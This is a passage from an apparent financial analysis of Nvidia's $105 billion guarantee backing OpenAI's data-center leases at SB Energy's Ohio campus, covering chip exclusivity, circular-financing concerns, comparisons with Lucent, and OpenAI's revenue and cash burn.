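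Nvidia would probably find tenants for some of the buildings if it could wait and accept a lower rent. Even a rent of $800 million a year per building, about 30% less than OpenAI pays, would cost Nvidia $22 billion across nine buildings in the example.

### What rating agencies and investors think

In June, S&P raised Nvidia's credit rating from AA- to AA, two steps below the highest grade, citing stronger results from growing demand for AI (Bhowmik, 2026, *AI Boom To Drive NVDA Higher?*). It also warned that spending on AI relied on capital markets. The upgrade came before reports of the guarantee, so it doesn't show that S&P considers the Ohio risk small. S&P also cited Nvidia's debt of only $8.5 billion, which had risen to $33.4 billion by late July.

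On August 27, S&P Global Ratings warned in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) that residual value guarantees and similar arrangements were making credit analysis more complex. The warning concerned hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rather than Nvidia. KBRA, another rating agency, included Nvidia in its August report on seven AI companies and found that their financial capacity remained strong but that growing commitments were reducing their flexibility. It recommended analyzing contingent support, which includes guarantees, separately from fixed debts. That seems sensible for the Ohio guarantee, because adding the full $105 billion to Nvidia's debt would overstate the risk and leaving it out would understate it.

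The rating agencies know little about OpenAI, whose default would trigger Nvidia's payments. David Tsui, a managing director at S&P, told The Information that "we don't see anything that goes on inside of them".

Investors disliked the July proposal. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% on the morning of July 27. Axios reported that the price of credit default swaps on its bonds, which pay out if Nvidia defaults, had its largest rise within a day since active trading began the previous November. The rise in swap prices suggests that some investors thought the guarantee would make Nvidia a slightly riskier borrower. The fall in the shares alone could have meant only that investors expected lower profits.

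Morningstar's analysts were less worried. In *Nvidia*, they kept their fair value estimate for the shares at $280 and wrote that they didn't view the report as a sign that demand for AI was "a mirage". They expected such guarantees to help Nvidia sell more equipment. Morgan Stanley's analysts raised a broader concern about hidden borrowing by large technology companies. Semafor's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026) quotes them as finding it "increasingly difficult for investors to assess companies’ total potential leverage".

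By late November, investors had become much more pessimistic about Nvidia for several reasons. Huang resigned on November 12, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. On November 20, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining possible accounting issues at the company. By then, the shares had fallen for seven straight weeks, their longest losing streak since 2008 (Tangermann, 2026, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*). The inquiry was at an early stage (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*), and its precise subject was unclear. The reports don't connect the inquiry to the Ohio guarantees.

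Nvidia has since said it plans to be more selective about financing AI projects, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). If it is, it is less likely to guarantee the remaining 3.75 IT-GW soon. Without that guarantee, Nvidia's maximum exposure would stay at $105 billion, but OpenAI would need another guarantor for that capacity.

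## Nvidia's exclusive chip supply and its stake in SB Energy

In exchange for Nvidia's guarantee, the buildings it covers must use Nvidia hardware for at least 20 years. The note on the guarantees in Nvidia's quarterly report lists no fee, so chip sales are the main return on the risk. Nvidia expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of hardware each time OpenAI equips the guaranteed buildings. It has also promised to buy shares in SB Energy, but at least half of that purchase can't happen until the delayed share offering.

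### What the exclusivity clause requires

The guarantee template requires each building to "exclusively install and deploy NVIDIA reference architecture" for its AI computing. A reference architecture is a chip company's standard design for a whole system, including which processors to use and how to connect them. Other manufacturers can build servers to such a design, so OpenAI probably doesn't have to buy every part from Nvidia. But the clause covers more than GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. OpenAI will use Nvidia's DSX platform, which also includes general-purpose processors and networking equipment, according to Nvidia's press release.

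Nvidia redacted the clause's list of technologies and some text at the end of the clause. That text may contain the "limited exceptions" that the quarterly report mentions. The exceptions could be minor, such as test equipment, or important, such as permission for OpenAI to use other chips when Nvidia can't deliver enough of its own. A customer committing for 20 years would normally ask for that kind of permission.

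Each building's 20 years of exclusivity start with its lease. It is less clear whether exclusivity continues if a guarantee ends early, for example because OpenAI reaches the required credit rating. Obligations usually end with the contract that contains them, unless the parties agree otherwise. But if exclusivity ended with the guarantee, OpenAI could open the buildings to rival chips just by improving its credit or giving SB Energy a bank guarantee instead, and Nvidia's lawyers are unlikely to have overlooked that. The phrase "not less than" 20 years also suggests that exclusivity continues, as does the termination clause, which expressly releases only Nvidia.

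The template has signature lines for Nvidia and the landlord but none for OpenAI, so OpenAI's own promise to use Nvidia hardware is probably in the leases or in a separate letter agreement that the template mentions. Nvidia redacted the name of the other party to that agreement.

The clause would also bind a tenant that replaced OpenAI, although Nvidia could presumably waive it if a good tenant wanted to use other chips.

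### Which buildings it covers

Nvidia's public statements suggest that exclusivity covers the whole campus. The press release calls Nvidia the exclusive provider of AI computing "at PORTS-Pike", and Kirkland & Ellis, SB Energy's lawyers, use almost the same words. According to the quarterly report, "the site will exclusively host NVIDIA AI infrastructure". Futurum concluded that all 8 IT-GW would run on Nvidia chips for the life of the lease. StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus* also describes all 8 IT-GW as Nvidia-based.

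The exclusivity clause in the published contract is narrower, covering "the Premises", meaning the one building that a particular guarantee supports. Nine such contracts would apply exclusivity to the initial 4.25 IT-GW but not to the other 3.75 IT-GW. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, also linked exclusivity to the 4.25 gigawatts in remarks that Jon Peddie Research quotes.

Nvidia's sales estimates fit the narrower reading better. According to Nvidia's question-and-answer post, its 12-gigawatt total for OpenAI would rise to about 16 if Nvidia extended the Ohio arrangement to the rest of the campus. If OpenAI already had to use Nvidia hardware there, the higher total wouldn't depend on Nvidia's decision to extend. If Nvidia declined, OpenAI would have to find another guarantor. A rival chipmaker is one of the few companies that might want that role, but it would be unlikely to guarantee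 buildings that could hold only Nvidia's chips.

Exclusivity is therefore firmly documented only for the guaranteed 4.25 IT-GW. The companies clearly plan to use Nvidia hardware in the rest. The public contract does not require this, but the letter agreement or the leases may.

### How much Nvidia expects to sell

In its post, Nvidia estimated that each generation of its systems in the guaranteed buildings would include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion.

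| Measure | Implied by Nvidia's estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue per GPU | $100,000 to $133,000 |
| Revenue per IT-GW | $35 billion to $47 billion |
| Computing load per GPU | about 2,800 watts |

The revenue per GPU includes a share of the other processors, networking and anything else Nvidia sells with the system, so it is not the price of a single chip. The number of GPUs will change between generations. If a later GPU uses twice as much electricity, only half as many will fit into 4.25 IT-GW. Nvidia's revenue estimate therefore depends on whether it can keep charging about as much per watt.

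The first set of hardware would be a large order even for Nvidia. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 25, and at that rate the order would equal roughly four to six months of sales. Nvidia would receive the money over about three years, as the buildings open.

Futurum calculated that one generation of chips would bring Nvidia revenue, not profit, of two to five times the amount at risk, which Futurum estimated at $42 billion to $85 billion. The guarantee's actual cap is $105 billion, and the revenue would be only 1.4 to 1.9 times that amount.

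Nvidia expects "multiple upgrade cycles" over 20 years but gives no number. Futurum expects the site to outlast at least five generations of chips. The table below compares chip replacement schedules for the guaranteed buildings, assuming revenue per generation stays the same.

| Time between replacements | Sets of hardware in 20 years | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 | $750 billion to $1 trillion |
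| 5 years | 4 | $600 billion to $800 billion |
| 7 years | 3 | $450 billion to $600 billion |
| 10 years | 2 | $300 billion to $400 billion |

OpenAI has not publicly committed to any of these schedules. The exclusivity clause restricts what it can install, but the public text doesn't require it to buy a minimum amount or replace hardware by a certain date. Upgrading would let OpenAI do more work with the same limited supply of power, but waiting would save money. Replacing the hardware every five years would cost $30 billion to $40 billion a year on average, compared with about $10 billion a year in rent for the nine buildings. Replacing it every seven years instead would save roughly as much each year as OpenAI would pay in rent.

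Nvidia doesn't specify in its post whether the roughly $600 billion it expects from OpenAI through 2030 is for the 12-gigawatt or the 16-gigawatt total. The 16-gigawatt total, which Rooprai and Bautzer reported, fits the Ohio range better, because at 12 gigawatts the revenue would be $50 billion per gigawatt, above that range.

The date is harder to explain. Almost all of the increase from 12 to 16 gigawatts is the unguaranteed part of the Ohio campus. Construction is due to last until 2032, so most of those eight buildings will probably open too late to bring in much chip revenue by 2030. Without them, the total would be $450 billion, or 12 gigawatts at $37.5 billion each.

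### Who would finance the chips

OpenAI will need money for chips by the time SB Energy finishes the first buildings, or soon after. If the first 800 megawatts are computing load, the hardware would cost $28 billion to $38 billion at Nvidia's rates. SB Energy's loans won't cover the hardware, because its part of the project as landlord ends with the racks.

OpenAI could buy the hardware with its own cash and borrowed money, or another company could buy it and rent it to OpenAI. Nvidia is trying to make renting easier. In August, it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure over time. The partners still had to sign definitive agreements, and Futurum listed as an open question whether this money would fund PORTS-Pike.

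Lenders are wary of accepting chips as security for a loan because each new Nvidia product makes the older ones less valuable, and Nvidia controls the release schedule. To reassure them, Nvidia offered to insure the six firms for up to 25% of the hardware's value, according to Futurum. If lenders financed the whole first set for the guaranteed buildings on those terms, Nvidia could owe another $38 billion to $50 billion on top of the guarantee. An OpenAI default could trigger both the insurance and the guarantee, and a slump would reduce the value of the chips and the buildings at the same time.

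Nvidia may also keep ownership of some of the hardware. Under the template, it can give notice and then enter a building to inspect, repossess, remove or sell any equipment it owns there, and the landlord gives up any claim to that equipment. An equipment lender or rental company would want these rights. They cover only property of Nvidia or its affiliates, so an independent financing company would need its own agreement with the landlord.

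### The option on the remaining 3.75 IT-GW

Nvidia can decide "in its sole discretion" whether to guarantee the rest of the campus, and it can add guarantees in phases. It could therefore probably guarantee one building at a time and stop if OpenAI's finances got worse.

Nvidia's choice of whether to guarantee the remaining buildings is largely about sales. At Nvidia's rates, the first set of hardware for those buildings would bring in $132 billion to $176 billion. At its October-quarter operating margin of about 67%, Nvidia would earn $89 billion to $118 billion in operating profit from that hardware. Guaranteeing the buildings on the August terms would raise Nvidia's maximum loss by about $93 billion.

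Nvidia's expected loss is much smaller than that maximum. In the earlier example where most of OpenAI's possible defaults happen in slumps, it was $6.6 billion on the first nine buildings, and the same assumptions give $5.8 billion for the other eight. Even at the lower profit estimate, Nvidia would come out ahead on average if its guarantee raised the chance of making the first sale by about 7 percentage points. The guarantee should easily do that if SB Energy can't finance the buildings without Nvidia, or if OpenAI would otherwise fill them with other chips.

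But the average does not reflect the main danger, which is that OpenAI could fail and leave Nvidia facing claims on all 17 buildings instead of nine, just as it lost a large customer. Nvidia's shareholders have already objected to a guarantee for the whole campus. Nvidia also has less to gain from guaranteeing the remaining buildings if a binding promise to use its hardware already covers them, and it could let OpenAI look for another guarantor first.

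Nvidia can wait, since SB Energy doesn't need to finish these buildings for several years. But if Nvidia waits too long, SB Energy may be unable to borrow the money for them in time, which would delay Nvidia's sales.

### What OpenAI gives up

OpenAI had spent the previous year trying to depend less on Nvidia. It has agreed to use 6 gigawatts of GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, and received warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares as part of that deal, according to Futurum. It has also ordered roughly 10 gigawatts of custom AI chips it is designing with Broadcom. Neither the AMD GPUs nor the custom chips can go into the guaranteed Ohio buildings unless one of the redacted exceptions allows it.

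OpenAI can still use chips from AMD and Broadcom, but it will need other sites for them, which may be hard to find because sites with enough power are scarce. Its plans total about 28 gigawatts, with 16 from AMD and Broadcom and 12 from Nvidia. The guaranteed buildings account for 15% of that total. If the whole campus used Nvidia hardware, the total would be nearly 32 gigawatts, and the campus would account for about a quarter of it.

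The bigger disadvantage for OpenAI is probably weaker bargaining power. A buyer that can switch suppliers can ask for a lower price each time it replaces its hardware. In Ohio, OpenAI will owe rent on buildings that can use only Nvidia's products, and Nvidia will know this when it sets its prices. OpenAI could limit what Nvidia charges by keeping its old chips longer or buying more from AMD and Broadcom for other sites, but these options work less well if most of its available electricity is in Ohio.

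OpenAI also loses the chance to match chips to tasks at the campus, where it plans to both train models and serve its products. Futurum describes Broadcom's chips as competing on the cost of inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI would still have to use Nvidia's chips in the guaranteed buildings even if its own custom chips turned out to be much cheaper for inference.

By a rough estimate, exclusivity could cost OpenAI as much as Nvidia's guarantee saves it. In the earlier financing example, borrowing at 7% instead of 10% saved about $170 million a year per building, or $31 billion for nine buildings over 20 years. Suppose the guarantee lowered SB Energy's interest rate by that much, and SB Energy passed the whole saving on to OpenAI. If rival chips could do the same work for 20% less in just one generation, exclusivity would cost OpenAI $30 billion to $40 billion.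 OpenAI may still have made a sensible choice, because without the guarantee SB Energy might not be able to finance the buildings at all.

Exclusive supply contracts can also raise competition-law problems. American law generally allows them unless they substantially reduce competition, and courts usually look at how much of the market a contract closes to rivals and for how long. Twenty years is a long time in the chip industry, but AMD and Broadcom have agreements with OpenAI for almost four times as much computing capacity as the guaranteed buildings will hold, so it would be hard to argue that this campus alone shuts them out.

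The argument would be stronger if Nvidia made similar deals at many sites. Futurum points out that no other chipmaker has offered this kind of credit support on a similar scale. It expects smaller cloud companies and governments to ask Nvidia for the same terms, and warns that Nvidia could use credit support as an "allocation weapon" wherever competitors pressure it. Nvidia wrote in its post that it would support only selected sites.

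### The investment in SB Energy

Nvidia announced in its August press release that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy "now". SB Energy's listing documents describe two investments of $1.5 billion each, at least one of which was not immediate.

| | Private placement | Prepaid forward |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Share price | Same as in the public offering | Apparently 10% less than in the public offering |
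| When Nvidia pays | When the offering closes | Before it receives the shares, on an unclear date |

In a private placement, a company sells shares directly to a chosen investor. In its placement, Nvidia will pay the same price as the public for a new class of non-voting shares, according to w.media. In a prepaid forward, the investor pays first and receives the shares later. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia gets a 10% discount in one of the two deals. That deal must be the forward, since the placement has no discount. At 10% off, $1.5 billion would buy shares worth about $1.67 billion.

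Nvidia had not paid for the placement by late November, because SB Energy had not yet sold shares to the public, but it may already have paid for the forward. That would explain why Nvidia used the word "now" in August, and why SB Energy, in wording that Renaissance Capital reproduces, calls Nvidia a "strategic investor" before it holds the new shares. But 정 reported in September that the second $1.5 billion would come after the offering. SB Energy's accounts don't settle the question, because it had only $997 million of unrestricted cash at the end of September but could have spent some of Nvidia's money by then. If Nvidia has paid for the forward, the offering's delay is holding up only half of the $3 billion.

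At the $60 billion valuation that bankers were considering, Nvidia would own about 5% of SB Energy. Nvidia is investing a fixed amount, so its stake would be larger at a lower valuation, reaching about 11% at $30 billion. The shares carry no voting rights, but the guarantee gives Nvidia more direct influence by letting it refuse changes to the leases.

Although the $3 billion is small next to the guarantee or the chip sales, it would roughly cover the equity needed for the first 800 megawatts in Ohio. But SB Energy doesn't have to spend it there, because the money is for general corporate purposes, according to Quartr.

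## Is the deal circular financing?

The deal is circular financing in the usual sense of the phrase, which is that a supplier funds or backs a customer that buys its products. Nvidia is backing OpenAI's lease on buildings that OpenAI will fill with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia rejects the label. Whether the arrangement does any harm depends mostly on OpenAI's ability to pay its bills with money from its own customers.

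### Four arrangements with one name

People use "circular financing" to describe a supplier lending to its customer, investing in it, guaranteeing its debts or paying it to buy the supplier's products. These arrangements carry different risks, and the Ohio deal does not include all four.

Nvidia isn't lending OpenAI money under the public terms. The chip financing Nvidia was reportedly considering in July would have been such a loan, but it wasn't part of the August deal. Nvidia could still do something similar by renting chips to OpenAI or insuring other firms' loans against those chips.

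Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, its customer. It is also investing in SB Energy, but SB Energy doesn't buy the chips for the campus.

Nvidia's guarantee is the main form of support in Ohio. It backs a lease rather than a loan, but the effect is similar because SB Energy's lenders will rely on OpenAI's rent for repayment.

AMD's warrants for OpenAI are an example of a supplier paying a customer to buy. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI can exercise all of them, and get almost 10% of AMD at one cent a share, if it buys all the chips in the agreement and AMD's share price reaches $600. Nvidia has announced nothing like this for Ohio. SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, but it did so as a landlord, to attract OpenAI as a tenant in Texas.

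A guarantee without a fee is still worth something to the customer, and a recent loan for chips that Anthropic rents suggests how much. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of the chips, backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion loan. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the backed debt and 8.5% on the unbacked debt. The 2.75-point gap overstates the value of Broadcom's backing, because the unbacked lenders are also repaid last.

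If Nvidia's guarantee saved that much on loans for 80% of the cost of the guaranteed buildings, it would be worth about $1.8 billion a year, or $9 billion over five years. That is about 5% of the cost of one generation of chips for those buildings. So if SB Energy passed the saving on as lower rent, the guarantee would be like a small discount on the chips. Unlike a discount of that size, though, the guarantee might persuade a bank to finance the buildings.

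### Where the money goes

| From | To | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Shares | $30 billion |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | Shares | $3 billion, in two parts |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | Guarantee, if OpenAI defaults | Up to $105 billion |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | Shares | $500 million |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | Rent in Ohio | About $19.5 billion a year (estimate) |
| OpenAI, or a company that rents chips to it | Nvidia | Chips for the guaranteed buildings | $150 billion to $200 billion per generation |
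| SB Energy | OpenAI | Warrants | Worth $5.5 billion in June |
| SB Energy | OpenAI | Software and services | At least $50 million through 2028 |

SoftBank is on both sides of the lease, because it controls SB Energy and is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. It sold its entire stake in Nvidia, the chip supplier, in late 2025, according to Axios.

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI (The News International, *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, 2026). It would have paid in ten installments of $10 billion as OpenAI built data centers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia" (quoted in Tunguz, *Circular Financing*, 2025). By February 2026, Jensen Huang was calling the pledge "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*,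 2026). Later that month, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's new funding round instead.

That $30 billion is the only large sum in the table that could go from Nvidia to OpenAI and back to Nvidia as payment for chips. Even if OpenAI spent all of it on the guaranteed buildings, it would cover only 15% to 20% of their first set of hardware. The rest has to come from OpenAI's customers, lenders or other investors. The $105 billion is a guarantee, so Nvidia pays nothing under it unless OpenAI defaults.

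### Does the deal make demand look larger than it is?

Critics suspect that AI companies are buying more computing than outside customers alone would pay for. In the Fortune article *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, Kahn (2025) asked how much of the AI boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back to it. Zitron describes a longer loop, in which Nvidia funds OpenAI, OpenAI rents Nvidia chips from cloud companies, and the cloud companies use the rent to buy servers with more Nvidia chips. He doubts that many other customers are buying, citing analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than 70% of AI revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

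Nvidia responds that it can't keep up with demand. Huang told investors in August that revenue would have grown much faster without supply constraints, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Tries to Defend Against Circular Dealmaking Accusations*. A shortage is good evidence that companies want the chips now, but weaker evidence that the public will pay for what the chips produce, because purchases funded by investors add to a shortage as much as those funded by customers.

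IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026), a post on a communications engineering society's blog, argues that Nvidia's involvement in lending is itself a warning, because lenders wouldn't need its help if the projects had "clearly proven cash flows". This goes too far, because a lender can believe in demand for AI and still doubt that one young company will pay rent for 20 years. Investors also lent $4.5 billion for Anthropic's chips without Broadcom's backing, but this is modest evidence of confidence because it was only 13% of the loan and Anthropic's lease lasts five years.

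The European Central Bank's position is more cautious and easier to defend. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". OpenAI has paying customers, but their number and spending are weak evidence of how much computing it would buy without support from its suppliers.

### Would one failure spread?

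In July, Axios summed up the worry as "everything's fine unless one of us has a problem", since a problem at one company would become a problem for both. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised the role of debt in circular AI deals in a letter to G20 finance ministers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks*. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

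Cross-holdings would add to the losses from the Ohio deal if OpenAI failed. Nvidia could lose most of its investment in OpenAI, on top of losing sales and making payments under its guarantee. SoftBank would lose money on both OpenAI and SB Energy, which would lose nearly all its future rent.

Gizmodo reports that Nvidia's Colette Kress replied to such concerns on the August earnings call by repeating that other customers could use its computing. That would help least in a general slump. Danni Hewson of the investment firm AJ Bell told Rooprai and Bautzer that, with so few companies in the field, "there was always going to be a degree of circular financing". The small number of companies explains why they are so entangled, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

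The guarantee also stops some losses from spreading. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would bear much of the cost that would otherwise fall on the banks and funds that lent money for the buildings, and Nvidia is better able to afford it than most lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, writes in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that the structures used to finance data centers "transform rather than eliminate risk". In Ohio, the guarantee moves risk from many lenders to one company whose own business depends on the same market.

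Regulators worry more about the total of such promises than about any one of them. In November, the Federal Reserve found that seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, had more than $3 trillion of purchase contracts, guarantees and data center leases that have not yet started (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that selloffs can get worse when "it is hard to know where risk resides". The European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion and saw parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

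The Fed's total is the most the companies could owe, not what they are likely to pay. It seems to cover only the period up to mid-2026, so it probably excludes the Ohio guarantee, which would add at most 3.5% to it.

### Do Nvidia's sales depend on its own credit?

Nvidia's support can lead to sales it might not otherwise have made. According to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's report, chip designers often guarantee the future value of their chips and also buy shares in their customers. The Fed concluded that a downturn could cost these companies much more than the liabilities recorded on their balance sheets. An analysis from Chicago Booth gives Nvidia's $6.3 billion agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity as an example of vendor financing, and concludes that nobody can measure such financing reliably.

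The Ohio sales that depend on Nvidia's guarantee are large but not most of its business. Sales of the first set of hardware for the guaranteed buildings, spread over three years, would make up 11% to 14% of Nvidia's revenue at the October quarter's rate.

Huang responded to the charge of circular financing by saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That answers anyone who thinks Nvidia is paying OpenAI's rent, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have signed the lease without help, because any guarantor can say the same until the borrower defaults. Nvidia itself says it steps in for AI labs with weak credit, so it agrees with its critics that these customers need its help. They disagree mainly about whether that is a problem.

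A better defense is that suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products, a practice called vendor finance. Aircraft makers have lent to airlines and guaranteed the future value of their planes, and General Motors has a division that lends to car buyers. The economics blog Noahpinion contrasts this with round-tripping, in which companies buy from each other so that both can report sales. It places Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI closer to ordinary vendor finance, partly because the revenue flows only one way. That is right about Nvidia, and the closest thing to round-tripping in the Ohio deal, SB Energy's purchase of OpenAI software, is tiny.

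The comparison with car loans has a limit. General Motors lends to many people, most of whom earn their wages outside the car industry. In Ohio, Nvidia is backing a single customer in its own industry.

### The telecom crash

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker that lent heavily to new phone companies in the late 1990s. Many of those companies went bankrupt when investors stopped funding them. Tunguz, a venture investor, collected figures on Lucent from company reports and press coverage. His comparison with Nvidia is out of date because it counts the abandoned $100 billion pledge, but the Lucent figures are still useful.

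| | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | $8.1 billion of promised financing | $108.5 billion of guarantees, including Ohio |
| Yearly revenue | $33.6 billion | $463 billion at the latest quarter's rate |
| Support as a share of revenue | 24% | 23% |

The shares are almost the same. Nvidia's share would be 31% if it included the $36 billion of computing that Nvidia has agreed to buy from AI clouds.

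Nvidia is in a much stronger position than Lucent in other ways. Lucent's customers bought equipment with money it had lent them, so it had already paid out the cash when they failed. Nvidia pays only after a default, and only the shortfall. Lucent's operations brought in about $0.3 billion of cash in fiscal 2000, whereas Nvidia made $77.5 billion of operating income in a single quarter.

Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad customer debts in 2001 and 2002, or 43% of what it had promised. The same percentage of the Ohio cap would be about $45 billion, close to the $44 billion in the earlier example of reletting at a low rent.

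Lost sales probably hurt Lucent more than bad loans. Its annual revenue fell 69%, from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, partly because it spun off some of its businesses. Nvidia's profits would protect it from a large guarantee payment, but they depend on sales that could fall as Lucent's did.

A supplier can also hasten a customer's failure, as Lucent did with WinStar. Lucent had promised WinStar $2 billion but refused a final $90 million, and WinStar filed for bankruptcy. Nvidia can't withdraw the guarantees it has signed in Ohio, but it can refuse to guarantee the remaining 3.75 IT-GW. If OpenAI were already struggling, lenders might take that refusal as a reason to pull back too.

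Tunguz argued in 2025 that Nvidia was safer than Lucent had been because Nvidia's four largest customers generated $451 billion of operating cash flow in 2024. That argument has weakened. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by five large cloud companies to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. The argument also applies less to the Ohio lease because the tenant is OpenAI, which resembles Lucent's fast-growing, loss-making customers more than it resembles Microsoft.

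Lucent also committed accounting fraud that inflated its reported sales. Tunguz found no evidence of fraud at Nvidia, but he wrote before the accounting inquiry there became public.

### How to tell harmful circularity from ordinary support

The best evidence of whether the deal is circular would be where OpenAI gets the money for its rent and chips. If the money comes mainly from customers, Nvidia has helped a growing business get buildings sooner. If Nvidia keeps buying new OpenAI shares when large bills are due, or repeatedly pays rent that OpenAI has missed, it is propping up its own sales.

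If lenders financed even one or two of the unguaranteed buildings without a supplier's backing, at an interest rate a few points higher, that would suggest they trust OpenAI to pay its rent. If they refused at any reasonable rate, the campus's financing would depend on Nvidia's credit rather than OpenAI's.

Ordinary support for a young company should shrink as the company matures. The contract allows for this by ending the guarantees if OpenAI reaches the required credit rating. It would be a bad sign if OpenAI still lacked that rating in the 2030s while Nvidia's guarantees grew faster than its sales.

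Tunguz recommends watching how much data centers use their chips, since a supplier can report excellent sales while its customers' servers sit idle. Nobody can check this in Ohio before 2028. An earlier warning sign, for Nvidia's business as a whole, could be customers' unpaid invoices growing much faster than its revenue. That would probably mean Nvidia was giving customers longer to pay, which is a form of lending.

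## Can OpenAI afford the lease?

OpenAI already earns enough to pay the rent on the first buildings in Ohio, but not enough to run the whole campus. Including electricity and chips, the full 8 IT-GW would cost roughly $79 billion to $98 billion a year. In late 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, and it was spending about twice that. It can afford the campus only if its revenue grows several times over, or if investors keep covering its losses into the 2030s.

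### Revenue and losses

OpenAI has not published full accounts. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially sent the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission a draft registration statement for a share offering, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). Until that document becomes public, most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from journalists who have seen its investor documents or talked to people who have.

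| Measure | Amount | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Operating loss, including share-based pay | about $13.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Annualized revenue | about $50 billion | End of September and end of November 2026 |
| Revenue for the year | about $35 billion | 2026, expected |
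| Cash burn | $45 billion | 2026, expected |
| Revenue for the year | about $105 billion | 2027, forecast |
| Cash burn | $40 billion | 2027, forecast |

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost 50% higher than in the second quarter and almost three times as high as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted loss grew much more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

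OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent sales pace projected over 12 months, rose 70% during the third quarter, according to 24matins' *OpenAI prépare déjà son avenir à Wall Street* (2026). It then stopped rising. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two months without growth are weak evidence about the 2030s, but OpenAI's plans allow for few such months.

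The measure is also a less reliable guide than quarterly revenue. The $50 billion figure OpenAI gave investors in October was $20 billion lower than the one it had given them a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the gap to a difference in method rather than a collapse in sales. The third-quarter results support that explanation, since sales grew by almost 50%.

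OpenAI should reach its $35 billion in revenue for 2026 even without further growth. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, 18% more than in the first quarter, so first-quarter revenue must have been about $5.7 billion. Those two quarters, the third quarter's $10 billion, and a fourth quarter at the $50 billion annual pace ($12.5 billion) add up to $34.9 billion.

The 2027 forecast of $105 billion in revenue is much harder to meet. If OpenAI starts the year at $50 billion in annualized revenue and adds the same amount every month, it has to reach about $160 billion annualized by December.

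### How long its money will last

OpenAI spent $8.5 billion more cash than it took in during 2025, according to Blake. It expects this gap, known as cash burn, to reach $45 billion in 2026, more than five times as much and roughly 80% above its own earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

It has covered the difference mostly by selling shares. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By the end of March the total was $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. But $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That left at most $87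 billion free of that condition.

OpenAI could also borrow about $4.7 billion from a group of banks under a credit facility it had not used by the end of March, according to IT Brief UK. At its average rate of cash burn for 2026, OpenAI would spend that amount in about five weeks.

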